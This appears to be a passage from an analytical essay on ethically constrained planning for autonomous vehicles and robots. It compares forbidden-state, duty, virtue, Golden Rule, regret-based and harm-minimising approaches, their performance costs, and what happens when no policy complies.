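Technical work has tried to reduce what the planner needs to know. Nashed wrote the 2024 extension, *Ethically Compliant Autonomous Systems under Partial Observability*, with Qingyuan Lu, Svegliato, Zilberstein and Stuart Russell. It is meant for situations such as passing a parked van that may hide a child.

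This relaxes one assumption but leaves the larger one in place. A partially observable Markov decision process, as *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021) defines it, still includes a transition function. It also adds an observation function that gives what the machine perceives in each state, so people have to supply more than before. Because the car now has only probabilities for where it is, people must also decide how much risk of being in a forbidden state, if any, the moral test allows. If it allows none, the car may be unable to pass any parked van.

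Robust planning comes closer to addressing the problem of a wrong model. The planner takes a set of possible models and searches for a policy that performs acceptably in all of them. Robohub's *learning robust controllers that work across many partially observable environments* gives the example of a robot that has to reach its goal safely wherever a rock lies. A robust version of the constraint approach could accept only policies that pass the moral test under every model in the set. It would protect people only against the modeling errors that the developer had anticipated.

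Zilberstein has also worked on correcting a model after the fact. In a 2022 abstract on UMass Amherst's *Research* page, he, Sandhya Saisubramanian and Ece Kamar call incomplete models inevitable and describe a machine that uses human feedback or its own exploration to learn penalties for unforeseen side effects. The machine may give up only a fixed amount of task performance to reduce those effects, so the task takes priority, which is the reverse of the constraint approach.

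De Sanctis and colleagues built a system without a transition model. Its rules cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements, and each has a default followed by exceptions. In their scenario, a robot helps diabetic patients with their exercises. If a patient is not exercising, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise. If the patient has done too few repetitions, it offers encouragement instead. If it has already offered encouragement, it asks the patient for input on a screen, and if the exercises have caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse. When several exceptions apply, the robot follows the last one. A separate program checks the rules against the robot's sensor data while the robot works, and people can change the rules without stopping it.

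De Sanctis and colleagues wrote nine rules and revised them after interviewing four academic experts. The experts disagreed about the rule that stops the robot from sharing a patient's data without consent. Two thought it protected the patient's autonomy, while a third regarded it as a legal requirement, and De Sanctis and colleagues sided with the third. All four experts had published on this type of rule, and none took part as a patient or nurse, so the interviews fall well short of the participation that Nashed and colleagues recommend.

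In all 750 simulated test cases, the robot's obligations matched the expected ones. The expected answers came from the same rules, so the result shows that the program follows its rules correctly but is little evidence that the rules are good. The system also reacts to present conditions without planning ahead, a weakness Svegliato and colleagues saw in Arkin's ethical governor. It can alert a nurse once a patient is in pain, but it cannot foresee that the current programme is likely to lead to pain and choose a gentler one.

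Constrained reinforcement learning still accounts for long-term consequences, but it doesn't require people to specify the transition probabilities. The machine tries out actions and records the rewards and penalties that follow. In a common version, the learning program gives penalties a weight, which it raises when the average penalty exceeds a set tolerance and lowers when the average falls below it. People still have to define the penalties and the tolerance. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) argues for this general kind of learning in city traffic, because methods that rely on rankings, weights or hand-tuned parameters fixed in advance may adapt poorly to real roads, whereas a learner can adjust to data.

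Learning gives a weaker guarantee. The linear program calculates the expected penalty exactly, given its model, while a learner has to estimate it from a limited number of trials. If a policy causes a serious collision once in 10,000 trips, there is about a 90 per cent chance that 1,000 trips will include none, and the policy will look safe. A learner may also have to commit violations to discover their penalties, so developers usually train it in a simulator. But a simulator is also a model that somebody had to build, and Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett warn that many failures, especially ethical ones, may not show up in simulation.

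## What compliance costs and what happens when no plan complies

Even with an accurate model and an agreed moral theory, a constraint planner usually does its task less well than an unconstrained one. Svegliato and colleagues measured this loss, which they call the price of morality, on three routes through their simulated city, as a percentage of the value of the best unconstrained policy. Reward in this task is travel time, so a price of 20 per cent means the trip takes roughly a fifth longer.

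| Moral principle | Setting | Route 1 (%) | Route 2 (%) | Route 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden states | No speeding | 14.55 | 15.33 | 20.12 |
| Forbidden states | No speeding, and below the limit in heavy traffic | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Duties | Tolerance 3 | 16.07 | 16.52 | 24.30 |
| Duties | Tolerance 6 | 11.96 | 11.80 | 21.37 |
| Duties | Tolerance 9 | 7.91 | 7.15 | 18.87 |
| Virtue ethics | Cautious recordings | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
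| Virtue ethics | Cautious and proactive recordings | 40.89 | 94.43 | 30.28 |

The loss from complying depends on the map as well as the moral theory. The unconstrained car drives 10 mph over the speed limit, so holding it to the limit lengthens cruising time by 13 per cent on a 75 mph highway and by 40 per cent on a 25 mph city street. For the library robot in the 2020 paper, Svegliato and colleagues reported a loss of 15.2 per cent.

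Two rows of the table are identical because the cautious exemplar drives as fast as the stricter list of forbidden states allows. A tolerance of zero would force the same driving under the duties framework, so its loss on route 1 would be 21.13 per cent. Raising the tolerance from 0 to 3 reduces that loss by 5.06 percentage points, raising it from 3 to 6 by another 4.11, and raising it from 6 to 9 by another 4.05. The reductions also shrink on the other two routes, because in a linear program each further unit of tolerance can reduce the loss by no more than the one before.

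### A price that should not have risen

In the last row, the price rises on all three routes with the larger set of recordings, and on route 2 it more than quadruples. This should be impossible. The virtue test permits an action in a state if any recording contains that pair, so adding recordings can permit more pairs but can never remove one. Every policy that passed with the cautious recordings still passes with the larger set, so the best policy cannot get worse and the price cannot rise. This also holds for the maximum over all states, because removing some actions leaves an ordinary Markov decision process, in which one policy is best from every state at once. Svegliato and colleagues nevertheless describe a price that increases with more recordings as appropriate.

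In their drawings of the policies, the car under the stricter list of forbidden states reaches the office by three roads, the last of them a highway. With both sets of recordings, it takes five roads and avoids the highway. But the definition permits the highway if the cautious recordings cover it, whatever the proactive driver does. Most likely, either the simulation required the car to match both styles of driving at once, or the cautious recordings in that run left out the highways. In either case, the 94.43 per cent figure reflects a stricter rule than adding recordings would produce.

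Under the published definition, adding recordings of a more careful driver will not make the car more careful unless the developer also removes the old recordings.

### Giving way, or not

The lane-merging simulation shows how behaviour changes with the tolerance. Each time step of waiting carries a penalty of 1, so a tolerance of 0.5 corresponds to an expected delay of half a time step for someone. Nashed and colleagues also tested a riskier version for the Golden Rule, in which some states have an extra chance of an accident.

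Their third framework, the veil of ignorance, hides some facts about a car's situation, such as its lane or whether it is moving. If the car's situation and another driver's differ only in the hidden facts, the values of the two situations must not differ by more than the tolerance.

| Moral principle | No policy | Always gives way | Depends on the state | Always continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
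| Act utilitarianism | – | Below 1.80 | 1.80 to 3.80 | From 3.80 |
| Golden Rule | – | – | Below 0.48 | From 0.48 |
| Golden Rule, riskier version | Below 0.50 | – | – | From 0.50 |
| Veil of ignorance, lane hidden | Below 1.69 | – | – | From 1.69 |
| Veil of ignorance, movement hidden | Below 1.50 | – | – | From 1.50 |
| Veil of ignorance, both hidden | Below 1.78 | – | – | From 1.78 |

The veil rows cover only policies without randomness. In the riskier Golden Rule case, no tolerance setting produces a car that sometimes gives way. Below 0.50 no policy complies, and from 0.50 upwards the car behaves as it would without ethical constraints.

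Act utilitarianism always yields a policy, because in every state some action has the best total for the other agents. But the framework doesn't limit how badly that policy can perform at the agent's own task. If a new car always arrives in the other lane and letting it in always gives the best total, a car with a tolerance of zero waits forever. Discounting can hide this, because at a discount factor of 0.99 an endless wait counts as a loss of only 100. Nashed and colleagues acknowledge that such policies may be unsuitable for deployment. They prefer the Golden Rule in this respect because it limits the effect on each of the other agents. But they define the limit for each action separately, so a driver who loses just under 0.5 at each of ten steps could lose almost 5 in all.

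Raising the tolerance does not always lower the price, even when the policy changes, because the price is the loss in the worst-affected state. Suppose obeying the moral principle causes a loss of 5 in one state and 3 in another. If a higher tolerance cuts the second loss to 1, the car does better but the price is still 5. Nashed and colleagues chose the maximum because an average could hide a badly affected state. They also concede that it is still hard to predict which policy a moral principle will produce, and recommend research on making these systems easier to interpret.

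Listing other agents also adds computing time. With four of them and about 100 states each, Nashed and colleagues generated policies in under a second. Generating the moral constraints usually takes more computation than solving the program afterwards. For the utilitarian and Golden Rule tests, if all agents have the same number of states, the worst-case number of operations grows in proportion to the number of agents and to the fourth power of the number of states, so doubling the states multiplies the operations by sixteen. The largest test had 14 agents with over 1,700 states each, which raises the worst case more than a millionfold over the smallest. Actual times grew much more slowly because most transitions were impossible and the program could skip them. It could skip fewer in open traffic, where a pedestrian may do almost anything.

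### When no policy passes

Kolker and colleagues, whose planner compares several moral theories, object that a constraint may leave no moral solution. Their planner builds on hypothetical retrospection, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's procedure for judging a decision by what was known at the time. For each policy, it constructs an argument from the standpoint of each possible outcome. An argument fails if a person looking back from that outcome could justly regret having missed a morally better one. The planner picks the policy whose arguments fail least.

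In their insulin case, Hal, a diabetic, has lost his supply and could take some from Carla, another diabetic, without her permission. In a simplified version with invented numbers, Hal survives if he takes the insulin, but there is a 10 per cent chance that Carla dies before she can replace it. If he looks elsewhere, there is a 30 per cent chance that he dies. Two ethical theories apply, one based on the number of deaths and the other on a prohibition of theft, and neither takes priority.

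If Hal takes the insulin, regret is justified whatever happens, because he could have avoided the theft. If he looks elsewhere, regret is justified only if he dies, since taking the insulin would have carried a lower risk of death. The chance of justified regret is 100 per cent for taking the insulin and 30 per cent for looking elsewhere, so Hal should look elsewhere. A constraint that allows no chance of either theft or death rules out both options and leaves him without guidance.

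In 2021, Nashed and colleagues defended the possibility that no plan will comply as a benefit, because it lets developers stop and reconsider both their technical approach and whether an autonomous system is the right solution.

At the design stage, Nashed's constraint-based approach is easier to defend than a regret-based one. Suppose a company is building a home-care robot for Hal, and its planner finds no permissible plan for a day when he loses his insulin. The company can then add a spare supply or an emergency call to the robot's options. A regret-based planner would send the robot out to look for insulin, and the developers might never notice that their design left Hal with a 30 per cent chance of dying.

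The benefit depends on what the developers do next, since Svegliato and colleagues also allow them to adjust the ethical context. In the riskier lane-merging case, the easiest adjustment is to raise the tolerance until the program finds a policy. At a tolerance of 0.50, it finds one in which the car never gives way.

If the model is right and a self-driving car starts with a policy that passes the forbidden-state test, it never reaches a state without a permitted action. Problems arise when the world differs from the model and the car has to plan again while it is moving. Suppose a crowd spills onto the road, and braking, swerving and continuing all now carry some chance of reaching a forbidden state. The program returns no policy, so what the car does depends on whatever default the engineers have built in, because the method doesn't provide one. Kolker and colleagues are right that a planner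 needs some way to rank bad options, although their ranking relies on probabilities from a model that has just proved wrong.

The ban on forbidden states does not distinguish between small and large risks. If braking has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting someone and continuing has a one-in-ten chance, the ban rules out both. Developers could instead cap the expected number of entries into forbidden states, which is still a linear constraint. A fixed cap can also be unattainable, but a program could first compute the lowest achievable risk and then do the task as well as possible at that level. In a finite model, such a program always has a solution. It could also alert developers whenever the lowest risk exceeds some threshold, which would preserve the warning that Nashed and colleagues value.

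That warning can already fail to appear. The simulated car may stay where it is for 120 seconds at a time, any number of times, and staying at home enters no forbidden state and neglects no duty. If every road carried a tiny risk, the forbidden-state program would still find a moral policy of never leaving home. So a system can be realizable even when its moral principle makes the task impossible.

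Svegliato and colleagues suggest requiring a policy to satisfy several theories at once as a possible way to resolve conflicts between stakeholders. This makes it more likely that no policy will comply, because each added theory can only shrink the set of permitted policies or leave it unchanged. On route 1, duties with a tolerance of 9 produce a loss of 7.91 per cent on their own. Combined with the stricter list of forbidden states, they produce a loss of 21.13 per cent, the same as the list alone, so the tolerance no longer has any effect. If one stakeholder forbids driving fast and another forbids holding up an ambulance behind, combining their principles may leave no permitted policy, which exposes the conflict but doesn't resolve it.

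### Guarantees that hold only on average

The duties framework reduces performance the least in the driving results, partly because it guarantees less. Nashed and colleagues note in their 2023 paper on fairness that constraints can guarantee behaviour in each instance, but that a constraint on expected behaviour may leave individual decisions without any guarantee. The duties test applies only to the car's average behaviour, while the forbidden-state and virtue tests apply to every action it takes.

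The planner uses up the tolerance wherever it saves the most time. At a tolerance of 9, the simulated car uses all of it on the first road of its route, where it drives at the speed limit even in heavy traffic. The average is within the tolerance, but the people who live on that road bear all the extra risk. A developer could prevent this by setting a separate tolerance for each road, but the trip would take longer.

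Limiting the average penalty also causes difficulty if the car has to plan again halfway. Suppose the car from the one-choice example, with its tolerance of 4, follows a policy that passed its moral test, happens to drive fast on one road, and then reaches a closure. It has already incurred a penalty of 10, so no new plan can keep the whole trip within 4. If the new plan gets a fresh tolerance of 4 instead, the expected penalty for this trip can reach 14, more than three times the original tolerance.

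Kolker and colleagues also doubt that randomised choice is morally acceptable. One possible reason appears in the insulin case, where a constraint planner with a suitable tolerance for theft could have Hal steal with probability 0.4. Someone who thinks the theft justified would want him always to take the insulin, someone who thinks it wrong would want him never to, and neither has any reason to favour a 40 per cent chance. Lotteries can be reasonable when several people have equal claims to something that only one can have, but the car randomises to use up the rest of its tolerance.

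Developers can insist on policies that never choose actions at random. The car in the single-choice example would then always drive slowly, and the time lost to compliance would rise from 1.2 minutes to 2. The problem would also stop being a linear program, because the planner would have to search among separate combinations of actions instead of mixing them.

### Avoiding harm before doing good

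Ranking policies is another way to guarantee an answer. *Ethical Markov Decision Processes with Moral Worth as Rewards* (Stojanovski, Bourdache and colleagues, 2024) describes a planner that first finds the policies that cause the least harm, then picks the ones among them that do the most good. The paper treats prudence near a school as a guideline, not a strict constraint. In a finite model, at least one policy causes the least harm, so this planner always returns a policy.

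People give the planner a list of moral values and mark each as positive, negative or neutral. They also specify whether each transition promotes, demotes or does not affect each value. Promoting a negative value counts as harm, and demoting one counts as repairing harm. The planner minimises harm caused minus harm repaired, plus a small fraction ε of the harm repaired. Without that last term, a policy that did harm and then undid it would rank equally with one that did none.

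Stojanovski and colleagues illustrate the ranking with three policies, which they colour red, green and blue:

| Policy | Harm caused | Harm repaired | Good caused | Harm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Green | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 + ε |
| Red | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

Since ε lies between 0 and 1, blue ranks first, green second and red last, even though red does the most good. But the formula can favour a policy that causes more harms if it repairs them. If ε is 0.1, a policy that causes three harms and repairs all three scores 0.3, which is better than the score for a policy that causes one harm and leaves it unrepaired.

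The strict order rules out doing harm for the sake of a greater good, and it avoids having to decide how much good would offset a given harm. But it also means that the smallest reduction in expected harm outweighs any amount of good. When outcomes are uncertain, two policies rarely have exactly the same expected harm, so the planner will seldom reach the second step, where it compares policies by the good they do. Stojanovski and colleagues leave ranking the values to future work, so a broken promise counts as much as a broken leg if each promotes one negative value.

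Their planner also has no separate reward for the task. Delivering a passenger counts only if somebody has listed it as a good, and even then avoiding harm takes priority. If every trip carries some risk and waiting at home carries none, this car never leaves home either. A constraint with a tolerance at least lets developers set how much risk a trip is worth.
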